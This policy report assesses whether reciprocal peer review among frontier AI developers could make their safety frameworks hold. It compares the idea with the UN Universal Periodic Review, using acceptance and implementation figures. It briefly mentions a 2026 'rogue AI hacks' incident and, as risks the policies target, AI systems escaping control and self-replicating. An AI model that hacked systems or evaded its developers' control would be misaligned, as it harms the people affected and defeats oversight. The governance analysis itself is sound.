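# Can reciprocal peer review among frontier AI developers make safety commitments stick?

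## What a safety commitment is and what peer review could add

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. All five have published a safety framework, which is a policy on severe risks such as a biological weapon that starts a pandemic or an AI system that its makers can no longer control. A framework covers what the developer tests its models for, which results trigger action, and what action the developer promises to take. The developers write the frameworks themselves and can rewrite them, so the promises may hold only until they conflict with something the company wants.

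One possible remedy is reciprocal peer review, in which members of a group take turns examining one another against an agreed standard and making recommendations. Governments review each other this way on human rights and money laundering, and American nuclear plant operators do so on reactor safety. Whether it would help among AI developers depends first on what they have promised and why some of those promises have already failed.

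### One threshold and what it triggers

A framework is essentially a set of if-then promises. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) describes a developer naming in advance the capabilities that would make it too dangerous to continue without further protection, and promising to add that protection or stop if a model reaches them.

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, for example. An AI system crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic promises to maintain a package of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for systems that cross the threshold. Classifiers, which are separate models that recognise dangerous content,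 screen what users ask and what Claude answers, and only trusted users get exemptions. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for ways round the safeguards. It also protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model without safeguards.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to assess the risks of their models, to define thresholds at which those risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, and to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

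METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks as of the end of 2025. It found capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting deployment in nine. Eight had conditions for halting development itself, and the other four named no circumstances in which the developer would stop building.

### What the law adds

Three American states now legally require developers to publish a framework, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, Senate Bill 53, came into force in January 2026 and requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Because the law requires compliance, a developer that breaches its own policy also breaches state law.

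New York's version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the duty to publish a framework has the same wording as California's. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A first fine would therefore be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, which is too little to deter these companies. But New York is preparing to enforce the law. Its attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois follows in 2027. Congress had passed no comprehensive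 law of its own by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

In the European Union, the duty is set out in a voluntary code of practice attached to the AI Act. Developers that sign must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This requirement is more specific than anything in the California wording.

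The American laws mostly leave the content to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's law. The companies have the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. But a developer that weakens its own threshold also weakens most of its legal duty. The voluntary policy that the public knows may also not be the legally binding one. Anthropic, for example, handles its state obligations in separate compliance documents.

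The laws also don't cover everything. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Senate Bill 53 did not apply to that year's OpenAI hacking incident. In November a state report recommended that California's government set baseline standards itself and require independent testing, as announced in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). But the two bills the governor has signed are narrower. One deals with organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. New York also has a proposal for compulsory independent audits, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

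### Promises kept and promises dropped

The best-known retreat is Anthropic's. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as one that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy without that pledge. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

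Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the old line as a commitment to pause, though the word "implicitly" leaves some room for doubt. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was a binding precommitment. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its word, and that some had concluded no lab's safety promises were worth anything.

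Anthropic (2026) defended the change by pointing out that it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to make compliance easy. Admitting that it could not meet the standard alone was more honest. That seems right, as far as it goes. But by Anthropic's account, the situation in which one company pauses while others continue had not yet arisen, so the company withdrew the pledge before anyone could find out whether it would hold.

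OpenAI narrowed its framework more quietly. The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes the 2023 version, under which OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk score after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The risks it tracked included persuasion, nuclear and radiological weapons, and models that copy themselves. By the December edition, OpenAI tracked only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and promised not to deploy a highly capable model until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. The shorter list is clearer evidence of narrowing than the new deployment rule, which may not be weaker than the old one, since OpenAI did the scoring before and judges sufficiency now.

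xAI simply ran late. In March 2025, after the Seoul deadline had passed, it had only a draft, with thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to manage risk. It had a finished framework by December.

In contrast to these cases, Anthropic kept a promise in May 2025, when it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards for the models it thought might need them. To do so, it had to develop classifiers good enough to block dangerous biological content. It went ahead without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold, though it could have used that uncertainty as an excuse not to. Still, the company described the costs as "reasonable", so the case is evidence about moderate sacrifices, not ones that would hand the lead to a rival. That same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from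 the threats it covered, but a new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, on the ground that the dangers in question did not call for protection against them.

Non-binding promises sometimes hold too. Anthropic set a public goal of building an internal method for breaking its own safeguards that would match all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. It finished in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The company picks goals it considers achievable, which makes it more likely to meet them.

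Anthropic turns up so often in this record partly because it keeps a public changelog and reports its own lapses. Developers that publish less may have done worse and left less evidence.

### Why commitments give way

The companies themselves name competition as the cause. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses and the others do not, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive defended the 2026 rewrite by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument could be true even though it is convenient for anyone who would rather not pause.

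Vague wording is another cause. Pistillo collects complaints that observers could reasonably disagree about what phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which OpenAI used for its weapons threshold, mean. Better drafting solves only part of the problem, because the science is also unsettled. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. Slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were on sale by the time the trials ended.

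The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research shows how serious this problem can be. In February 2026, Anthropic described it as compressing two years of progress into one. In April it explained that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. On November 10 the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier the company had said its newest released model did not meet it. Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But an outsider trying to hold Anthropic to its promise would struggle to say which day the promise came due. In its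 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had already judged it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

A developer can also amend its own commitments. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust set up to oversee the company's mission. Nobody outside has to agree, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. The policy has gone through nine versions in under three years, five of them in 2026. Many of the changes were harmless or improvements, and a policy on such a fast-moving technology has to change. But the company can use the same procedure to fix a bad definition or to drop a burdensome promise.

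### Four ways a review could change conduct

Peer review could help developers learn from each other. A developer may have weak safeguards because it doesn't know that better ones exist or what they cost. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and no more expensive to adopt. To act on that promise, it has to find out what its competitors are doing, which it could learn from a review.

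Reputation is another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then became much more interested in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral witness to his own company's influence, but the mechanism is believable. It works only if recruits and customers can tell which companies follow which practices, and a published review by people who understand the work would help them do so.

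Peers can also put pressure on each other directly, and a review among rivals might do this in a way that no outside reviewer could. Anthropic has promised to delay development if its safety measures fall behind its competitors', provided it has strong evidence that every developer with the most capable models has catastrophic risk contained. The company admits that it will often lack the information to know whether that condition holds. If every developer would hold back so long as the others did, credible evidence about the others would be very valuable. But a review that finds one developer skimping on safety could also give the rest a reason to do the same.

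Finally, a review can inform outsiders who can punish a developer. A finding that a developer had departed from its own framework would be useful to the New York attorney general, a large customer, or an insurer. But this makes learning from the review harder, because people speak less freely about their failures when a prosecutor will read the notes.

All four depend on reviewers who see enough and say what they think. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's, and the White House accord of September 2026 urged the industry to take similar steps. But OpenAI seems unlikely to give Anthropic that access. A rival might also be harsh because it competes with the company under review, or go easy because its own turn comes next. Going easy for this reason is called reciprocal leniency. If it prevails, the result would probably be ritual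 compliance, in which developers hold the meetings and publish the documents without changing what they do.

### Following the framework, and whether it is any good

Reviewers can check whether a developer follows its own framework (a compliance review) or judge whether the framework is good enough (an adequacy review).

An episode from 2024 shows how reviewing compliance differs from reviewing adequacy. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy page that one round of tests finished three days past the three-month limit. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months because the short deadline had led teams to rush. A compliance reviewer would have recorded a three-day breach under the old rule, but none under the new one, even if the tests had come another two months later. Only an adequacy reviewer would ask whether six months is too long to leave a fast-improving model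 untested. It may not be, since careful tests twice a year may well be better than rushed ones four times a year, but someone should have to justify the interval.

Compliance review is easier to organise because developers judge each other by the standards each wrote for itself. But it can do almost nothing about the ways developers have weakened their commitments over the past two years. Anthropic followed the proper procedure when it removed its pause pledge, and OpenAI complies with a list of risks that no longer includes persuasion. To object to either change, a reviewer needs a standard that the developer did not write, and the industry has none. Pistillo reports that the frameworks differ too much for anyone to check one against another, and that experts have graded them poorly. A fair starting point would be a British government recommendation he cites, that thresholds be specific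 enough for several observers with the same information to agree on whether a model has met them.

### When a commitment counts as having stuck

A commitment sticks if the developer keeps it when doing so requires a sacrifice. Keeping a promise that is easy to keep is not evidence either way. Withdrawing a promise because it is about to require a sacrifice counts as a failure, even if the developer follows its amendment procedure exactly and explains its reasons candidly.

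Peer review works if conduct changes more than it would have without the review. This is a demanding test, because developers do some of the right things anyway. For example, Anthropic published plans for its ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024 and activated them in May 2025 without any peer review. If rivals had reviewed the company in early 2025 and recommended activating the safeguards, it would have carried out the recommendation in full by May, and the review would have looked successful without changing anything. The review would have made a difference if it had instead recommended keeping sophisticated insiders within the security standard, and Anthropic had then dropped its new footnote excluding them and paid for the extra protection.

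## The UN Universal Periodic Review: what states recommend and accept

In the Universal Periodic Review, the 193 member states of the United Nations take turns examining one another's human rights records. Every recommendation and answer is public, so researchers can count what reviewers asked for and what governments agreed to do.

The UN General Assembly ordered the Universal Periodic Review in 2006, when it set up the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, to replace a commission that had lost credibility. Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, had complained that governments joined the commission "to protect themselves against criticism or to criticize others". *The Universal Periodic Review and the UK* (Lane, 2026) describes how Annan proposed a "chamber of peer review" that would look at every state and all of its obligations. Reviewing every state was supposed to keep politics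 out of the process. It has only partly done so, and governments have found several ways to go through the review without promising much.

### One review, step by step

The Universal Periodic Review assesses each state against the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the human rights treaties it has joined and any voluntary pledges it has made. Reviewers also consider the law of armed conflict where it applies. A government chooses its treaties and pledges, much as an AI developer writes its own safety framework, but it cannot opt out of the Declaration. According to Shah and Sivakumaran's *The Use of International Human Rights Law in the Universal Periodic Review*, Liechtenstein noted during the negotiations that including the Declaration would let reviewers raise the whole set of rights, however few treaties a state had joined. Reviewers can therefore judge whether a state's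 commitments are adequate, as well as whether it has kept them.

Reviewers get three documents before the session, as Shah and Sivakumaran explain in *Complementing UN Human Rights Efforts Through Universal Periodic Review* (2024). The government under review writes one. The UN's human rights office compiles the other two, one from what UN bodies have already found and one from submissions by non-profits and other outsiders. Reviewers therefore don't have to rely on the government's own account or investigate anything themselves.

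The session in Geneva lasts three and a half hours. The state under review has 70 minutes to present its report and reply to comments, and the other governments share the remaining 140. Any UN member may speak, whether or not it sits on the Council, but each gets only about three minutes. Non-profits may watch but not speak, so they lobby delegations beforehand to raise their points for them. Lane reports that in the early years some governments spent most of their time on the opening presentation, and many answered questions in batches, which left most of the issues unaddressed.

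Three states, drawn by lot, then help prepare a report that lists every recommendation. The average state received 210 recommendations in the third cycle (2017 to 2022), up from 111 in the first (2008 to 2011).

The government either accepts each recommendation, which is a promise to act, or notes it, which acknowledges it without a promise and in practice is usually a polite refusal. Neither answer is legally binding. The government can answer at once or wait for the Council's next full meeting, which gives it a few months to consult at home. It can also accept only part of a recommendation. When Bolivia recommended in 2015 that the United States ensure the right to water in line with a General Assembly resolution, the US accepted part of the recommendation but added that it did not regard the resolution as binding. Governments differ in how much they explain their answers. New Zealand gave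 detailed reasons for every answer in 2024, while some of the states reviewed around the same time noted recommendations without giving any reason.

Finally, the Council adopts the outcome at a full meeting, where non-profits may comment. The next review comes about four and a half years after the last one and should cover what the government did about the recommendations it accepted. A government that accepts a recommendation therefore agrees to face questions about it later. It can avoid most of those questions by accepting few recommendations, and still complete the review. *Achieving Universality* (Lane and Storey, 2026) records that Israel accepted 70 of the 240 recommendations it received in 2018 and noted the other 170. The Council still adopted the outcome.

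### Vague requests and specific ones

UPR Info, a non-profit that follows the review, keeps a database of all the recommendations. It sorts them into five categories on a scale that the researcher Edward McMahon developed, based on the verb and the action the reviewer wants. For example, a recommendation to continue an existing policy goes into category 2, and one to repeal a particular law goes into category 5. Lane used the database to calculate how common each category is and how often governments accept the recommendations in it. Each cell below gives the figures for the first, second and third cycles, in that order.

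| What the reviewer wants | Share of all recommendations | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Share information or seek help | 2%, 0%, 1% | 97%, 94%, 71% |
| 2. Continue a present policy | 14%, 17%, 20% | 95%, 96%, 96% |
| 3. Consider a change | 10%, 7%, 6% | 60%, 54%, 51% |
| 4. Take action of a general kind | 39%, 39%, 37% | 82%, 86%, 87% |
| 5. Take a specific step | 34%, 37%, 37% | 56%, 53%, 52% |
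| All recommendations | 100% | 73%, 73%, 75% |

Governments accept vague recommendations more often than specific ones. In the third cycle, they accepted almost every recommendation to continue what they were already doing and 87% of those for general action, but only about half of those for a specific step. If AI developers behaved like governments, Anthropic would almost certainly accept a recommendation to keep improving its tests, but there would be roughly a 50% chance of it accepting one to go back to testing every three months.

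The overall acceptance rate of 75% makes the review look more demanding of governments than it is. Multiplying each category's share by its acceptance rate shows that about a quarter of the recommendations accepted in the third cycle only asked the government to continue what it was doing. Another quarter asked for a specific step, and most of the rest asked for action in general terms.

Still, half of the specific recommendations is a lot. On these figures, the average state accepted about 40 of them in the third cycle. The number of distinct promises is smaller, because the database counts a recommendation once for each government that makes it. But a procedure that can't compel anyone has got governments to make many concrete promises in public, and they can't plausibly claim later that they didn't know what they were promising.

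The trend over time is less encouraging. Overall acceptance rose by two percentage points between the first cycle and the third, but acceptance of specific steps fell by four. Meanwhile, recommendations to continue a present policy grew from 14% of the total to 20%. Lane thinks this could be good news, since a reviewer might recommend continuing a policy because the government has already acted on earlier advice. It could equally mean that more reviewers are asking for nothing. The categories can't distinguish between these explanations because they record what the reviewer asked for, not whether the existing policy was good.

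Governments accept Category 3 recommendations, which ask them only to consider a change, about as rarely as they accept specific steps, even though considering a change seems less demanding. Lane quotes an explanation from McMahon and a co-author, Marta Ascherio. Reviewers tend to use "consider" for the most contentious subjects, such as when Western governments ask African ones to consider decriminalising same-sex relations. A government may refuse even to consider this, partly because it might later have to report what it concluded.

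Governments may reject specific recommendations only because these tend to deal with touchier subjects. *The relational politics of shame* (Terman and Voeten, 2017) provides the best check on this. It reduces the five categories to three levels of severity and compares recommendations on similar subjects, while allowing for stable differences between countries. Governments were still 28 percentage points less likely to accept a recommendation at the most demanding level than one at the mildest. Subject mattered too, but less. Recommendations about women, children and trafficking were 10 points more likely to be accepted than the baseline, and those about migration were 6 points less likely. Since the study used only eight broad subject groups, some of the gap may still come from differences within a group, but it is unlikely that all of it does.

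Acceptance also differs by region, though less than it does by category. Lane gives these rates for the UN's five regional groups:

| Regional group | First cycle | Second cycle | Third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | 82% | 85% | 81% |
| Africa | 76% | 78% | 80% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 74% | 75% | 74% |
| Western Europe and others | 67% | 68% | 70% |
| Asia-Pacific | 70% | 67% | 68% |

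A high acceptance rate is good evidence that a government wants to look cooperative but weak evidence of anything else, so these rates don't rank groups by good behaviour. The Western group, which consists mostly of rich democracies, has one of the two lowest rates. A government might accept little because it resents criticism, or because it promises only what it intends to do. Another might accept nearly everything because it expects nobody to check.

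### Friends and rivals

Terman and Voeten were mainly interested in politics. They examined 41,066 recommendations from the first cycle and part of the second, along with four kinds of tie between governments: how similarly they vote in the General Assembly, whether they are military allies, whether one supplies the other with arms, and whether one gives the other aid.

Terman and Voeten first studied the reviewing governments, which choose whose reviews to speak at and speak at only about a quarter of those they could. Simply comparing what friends and rivals say could mislead, because the governments that speak may differ from those that stay silent. Terman and Voeten therefore used a statistical model that jointly estimates the decision to speak and the severity of what the government then recommends.

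States were more likely to make recommendations to their friends, and those recommendations were milder. When two governments' voting records were closer by one standard deviation (a typical difference), the average recommendation was 0.13 points milder on a scale from 1 to 3. Military allies were also slightly milder, as were arms buyers reviewing their suppliers and governments reviewing others in their own region. Aid donors were milder toward countries that received a large share of their aid. Most of these effects are small, and friends were sometimes harsh. Terman and Voeten counted 1,454 recommendations of the highest severity from military allies.

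Some reviews were extremely polite. Of the 64 governments that spoke at Tunisia's review in 2008, more than 50 used their time to congratulate it. Japan, which gave Tunisia aid, called it a model of democracy. France, another donor and the former colonial power, avoided torture and free expression as topics.

Terman and Voeten found, however, that governments were more likely to accept recommendations from friendly states. The likelihood of acceptance was 6 percentage points higher when the reviewer's voting record was one standard deviation closer to the government's own, after controlling for the recommendation's subject and severity. Among the most demanding recommendations, the difference was 8 points. Governments were also 5 or 6 points more likely to accept recommendations from their arms suppliers. The results for military alliances and aid were less consistent.

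Terman and Voeten explain this by arguing that criticism from a friend is informative. A government expects its enemies to attack it and can dismiss their criticism as propaganda. A friend has reasons to keep quiet, so when it does complain, it probably cares about the issue, and ignoring it could damage a valuable relationship. On this view, the review gets what influence it has from the same political ties that make reviewers too gentle.

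This is plausible, but the data would look much the same if friends picked recommendations they knew the government would accept. Two recommendations can have the same subject and severity in the database even though the government welcomes one far more than the other. A friendly diplomat can also ask beforehand what the government would accept. If this is common, the extra acceptances come from leniency and don't show that friends have special influence. Terman and Voeten's controls reduce this worry but don't remove it, and their study doesn't track what governments did after the review.

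Governments can also go easy on their friends by raising comfortable subjects. In *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021), Terman and Byun used data from the review and found that favouritism varies a lot from issue to issue, depending on how sensitive the issue is for the government under review. Governments press their rivals on subjects that threaten those rivals' power and legitimacy, and keep to safer ones with their friends. So a friend can make a specific and demanding recommendation, which counts as severe in UPR Info's categories, about something the government doesn't much mind discussing. Measures based on the wording of recommendations therefore probably understate how lenient friends are.

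Another worry is that governments go easy on each other in exchange for leniency. Terman and Voeten tested for something close to this by checking whether governments were gentler in years when they faced a review themselves. Governments were more likely to speak in those years, but no gentler. Since the order of reviews is more or less random, this is fairly good evidence that an approaching review does not by itself make a government gentler.

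But this doesn't rule out reciprocal leniency. Every government comes up for review every few years, so one that wants to trade favours has a reason to be lenient every year, which a comparison between years would not detect. Terman and Voeten note that friendly governments often offer praise in the expectation of getting the same treatment later. They quote a diplomat who said that many states see the review as a way to "protect" and "support" each other. The safest conclusion is that the favours depend more on long-standing friendships than on the timing of reviews. That is only partly reassuring for a review among AI developers, who are rivals but share an interest in not embarrassing the industry.

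### Whether bad records attract criticism

*State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review* (Cox, 2019) tests whether a government's actual conduct affects its review or politics alone decides it. Cox compared the recommendations that governments received with their scores in an independent human rights dataset. The main score runs from 0 to 14 and covers rights such as freedom of speech, religion and movement, and free elections. Cox counted only recommendations for general or specific action on civil and political rights, so that empty praise could not inflate the total. The data covered the first cycle and 126 reviews from the second.

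Governments with worse records received more recommendations. Each one-point improvement on the scale went with almost four fewer recommendations, after allowing for the size of the country's economy and population and for the lower number of recommendations in the early sessions. The exact figure deserves some caution because Cox counted a recommendation twice if it dealt with two issues. But the pattern held in every region and for women's rights taken separately.

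Governments with worse human rights records received more recommendations of every kind, so the proportion that called for action, rather than offering praise or advice to carry on, changed little or not at all. African and Latin American states received fewer of the stronger civil and political recommendations than their records would predict, and European states received more. Cox takes this as support for the complaint that some governments fill the list of speakers with friendly states.

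These findings are compatible because a friend's silence does little harm when a hundred other governments may speak. A former head of the UN office that supports the review writes in the foreword to Lane's book that an average of about 105 governments review each state. With that many reviewers, at least one will usually have a reason to raise the main problems and nothing to lose by doing so. Reports from outsiders make this easier because the critic doesn't have to discover the problem. The UN review can therefore work despite a lot of favouritism between individual states, but a review among five AI developers would have far fewer critics to speak up when one stays silent.

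### Refusing to take part

Lane and Storey argue that the review no longer has the "100% participation" that the UN's human rights office was still advertising in July 2026. Some of the gaps they describe are excusable. Cabo Verde, a small state, did not submit a report for its first review because it lacked the capacity, but it still attended the session. Ukraine asked for a postponement because of the Russian invasion, and its review is now due in January 2027. Myanmar's third review has remained unfinished since the 2021 coup because the UN has not decided who represents the country.

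Israel was the first state to boycott its review. It broke off relations with the Council in March 2012, after the Council ordered an investigation of Israeli settlements, and it did not appear on January 29, 2013. The Council called on Israel to cooperate and postponed the review. After several months of diplomacy, Israel agreed to return, and the review took place that October. Israel later missed two of the meetings at which the Council adopted the results of Israel's reviews, but it had sent in its views, so the Council could finish without it.

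Nicaragua abandoned its review halfway through. At its session in November 2024, it received 279 recommendations from 88 states. The following February, after UN experts presented a report on the country, it announced that it was withdrawing from the Council, and it never answered the recommendations. The Council postponed adopting the outcome. When Nicaragua again failed to appear, the Council postponed it a second time and repeated its request for cooperation. The review was still incomplete by the summer of 2026.

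The United States went further, announcing in August 2025 that it would not take part in its review that November. It sent neither a report nor a delegation. The Council passed a decision expressing regret, asked the US to resume cooperation and moved the session to November 2026. On November 10, 2026, the US stayed away again. ABC News' *The US to become first nation* (2026) described the US as the first country to skip a regular review entirely. A State Department spokesperson called the Council an "irredeemable body" and accused it of anti-American rhetoric, according to CBS News' *U.S. set to become first nation* (2026).

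The Council's rules require it to address "persistent non-cooperation" as appropriate, once it has exhausted all efforts to persuade the state, but they don't define persistence or name a penalty. Twelve days before the second American absence, ISHR, a non-profit that works with human rights defenders, published *Human Rights Council must urgently address persistent non-cooperation with the UPR* (2026), which urged the Council to act during the current cycle. Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) called on governments to ensure that there were consequences. There have been none so far. The UN put off discussing its response until early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Skips U.N. Human Rights Review for Second Straight Year* (2026).

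Lane and Storey worry that other states will follow if withdrawal has no consequences. Two decades of near-complete attendance suggest that most governments want to take part, and Israel's return suggests that persuasion can bring back a government that still values its place in the group. But the Council responded to Israel, Nicaragua and the United States in almost the same way, by expressing regret, asking them to take part and setting a new date, and this has worked only once. The review has no backstop, meaning an authority or market outside the peer group that can penalize a government when peer pressure fails, so a government that doesn't care what its peers think can refuse to take part.

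## The UN Universal Periodic Review: what states carry out

A government that accepts a recommendation has about four and a half years to act on it before its next review. The UN encourages governments to submit a progress report halfway through but doesn't require one, and it has no official procedure for checking what they do between reviews. To find out how many of these promises governments keep, researchers have to collect evidence country by country. Lane discusses two studies that did this for many countries and reached very different answers, and knows of no such study for any cycle after the first.

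### Two counts of the same promises

The larger count, UPR Info's *Beyond promises* (2014), covers 165 countries. About two and a half years after each review, UPR Info asked what had become of each recommendation. It asked the government, the non-profits and UN agencies that had taken part, and the country's national human rights institution (an official watchdog, such as an ombudsman). Non-profits sent more than 800 submissions. Governments sent only 30 progress reports, UN agencies 37 submissions and national institutions 27. Together these addressed 11,527 of the 20,452 recommendations.

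UPR Info concluded that governments had fully implemented 18% of those 11,527 recommendations and partly implemented another 30%. It reported that this combined 48% had "triggered" action, but the evidence doesn't show causation, since the informants only described what governments did after the review. Nobody commented on the other 8,925 recommendations, so the true rate for all 20,452 could be well above or below 48%. Governments are known to have acted on about 27% of the total.

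The 48% also depends on how UPR Info scored the claims it received. It gave a recommendation 1 point if an informant claimed full implementation and 0 if an informant claimed that nothing had happened, then averaged the claims. An average of 0.66 or more counted as full implementation, and one between 0.33 and 0.65 as partial. If a government claims full implementation and a local non-profit claims that nothing has happened, the average is 0.5. The recommendation then counts as partly implemented and adds to the 48%, even though one of the informants must be badly wrong. Averaging makes sense when informants see different parts of a reform, but not when they disagree about whether there was a reform at all. The problem probably affects a minority of the scores, because so few governments replied. For the United States, for example, only non-profits did.

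The Universal Rights Group, a think tank in Geneva, took a simpler approach in 2016. It read the reports that 74 governments wrote for their second review and counted what they claimed to have done in response to the first. The table gives both sets of results, as Lane reports them.

| | UPR Info | Universal Rights Group |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 165 | 74 |
| Time since the review | About two and a half years | About four years |
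| Main informants | Non-profits | Governments |
| Fully implemented | 18% | 48% |
| Partly implemented | 30% | 20% |
| Not implemented | 49% | 25% |
| Impossible to tell | 4% | 7% |

Governments had an extra year and a half in the second study, and some leave the work until their next review is close. But Lane thinks the choice of informants probably matters more, and the regional figures suggest the same. In Latin America and the Caribbean, full implementation was 12% in one study and 53% in the other, and governments there are unlikely to have more than quadrupled their results in eighteen months. The Universal Rights Group itself remarked that it would take "a brave government indeed" to admit to the UN that it had implemented none of its recommendations.

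Lane averages the two studies and gets 33% fully implemented, 25% partly and 36% not at all, reasoning that governments overstate implementation and their critics understate it. This is a sensible guess, but the two biases may not be the same size. Both studies found that Eastern Europe did best and the Asia-Pacific region worst, so they probably reflect some real differences in conduct. But the overall rate of implementation they report depends heavily on who is asked. A review among AI developers would have the same problem if it relied on the developers' own progress reports.

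### Which recommendations governments act on

According to UPR Info, governments acted on 55% of the recommendations they had accepted and 19% of those they had only noted. They acted on 66% of their voluntary pledges, which are commitments they proposed themselves.

Governments also act more often on recommendations that ask for less. They took some action on 64% of the recommendations to continue a present policy and 52% of those for general action, but only 35% of those for a specific step. By the middle of the cycle, they had fully implemented just 13% of the specific ones. Part of the gap between general and specific recommendations comes from the measurement, since almost anything a government does can count as partial implementation of a request to "take further steps" on education, while an outsider can check much more easily whether it has repealed a law.

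How often governments acted also depended on the subject. They acted on 61 of the 78 recommendations about HIV and AIDS, where UN agencies offer a lot of practical help, but did nothing about 46 of the 51 on freedom of movement. Press freedom, the death penalty and the treatment of human rights defenders were also among the subjects they acted on least. UPR Info points out that many of these subjects concern a government's control over its own population, which rulers are reluctant to loosen.

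The 19% for noted recommendations is perhaps the most interesting of these figures. In February 2009, Canada declined to reconsider its opposition to the UN declaration on indigenous peoples, but it endorsed the declaration in November 2010. China refused that same month in 2009 to reduce the number of crimes that carry the death penalty, then cut it from 68 to 55 two years later. UPR Info takes such cases as a sign that a recommendation can work even after a government rejects it, but they could equally show that governments often do what reviewers want for their own reasons.

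Governments tend to accept recommendations they already mean to carry out and refuse those they don't, so there would be a large gap between the two rates even if acceptance had no influence. The 36-point difference between 55% and 19% therefore doesn't measure how much more likely a government is to act because it accepted a recommendation.

### Whether the review caused the change

At Sierra Leone's review in May 2011, Slovenia recommended that the country ratify two international conventions on child labour, and Sierra Leone ratified both the following month. UPR Info presents this as a success story, but a government that can ratify two treaties within a month of a recommendation had probably already begun the work. Greece set up a new asylum service after the United Kingdom, among others, recommended an asylum system "consistent with EU standards". As the wording suggests, Greece already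 had obligations to the European Union.

The link between recommendation and reform is sometimes even weaker in UPR Info's *The Butterfly Effect*, a later collection of success stories. Indonesia had recommended that Finland continue its efforts against discrimination and against violence toward women and children. Finland then passed an equality reform that, among other things, protected transgender and intersex people. The collection lists this reform among the review's "direct results", although Indonesia had only asked Finland to continue what it was already doing. UPR Info concedes in the same publication that a recommendation's effect is hard to isolate because other human rights bodies often ask for the same thing. Lane makes the broader criticism that researchers have often counted the recommendations governments implemented and treated the total as the review's impact.

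A government can have a higher implementation rate than another even though the review changed its conduct less. Suppose, for example, that one government accepts 100 recommendations, 40 of which ask for steps already under way. It completes 36 of those 40, all of which it would have completed without the review. It also carries out 18 of the 60 that ask for something new, but would have carried out 12 of those 18 anyway. Its implementation rate is 54%, almost exactly the rate UPR Info found for accepted recommendations, but the review changed its conduct on only 6 of the 100. Suppose a second government accepts 100 recommendations that all ask for something new and carries out 30, of which it would have carried out 10 without the review. Its rate is only 30%, but the review led to 20 of those actions, more than three times as many as for the first government.

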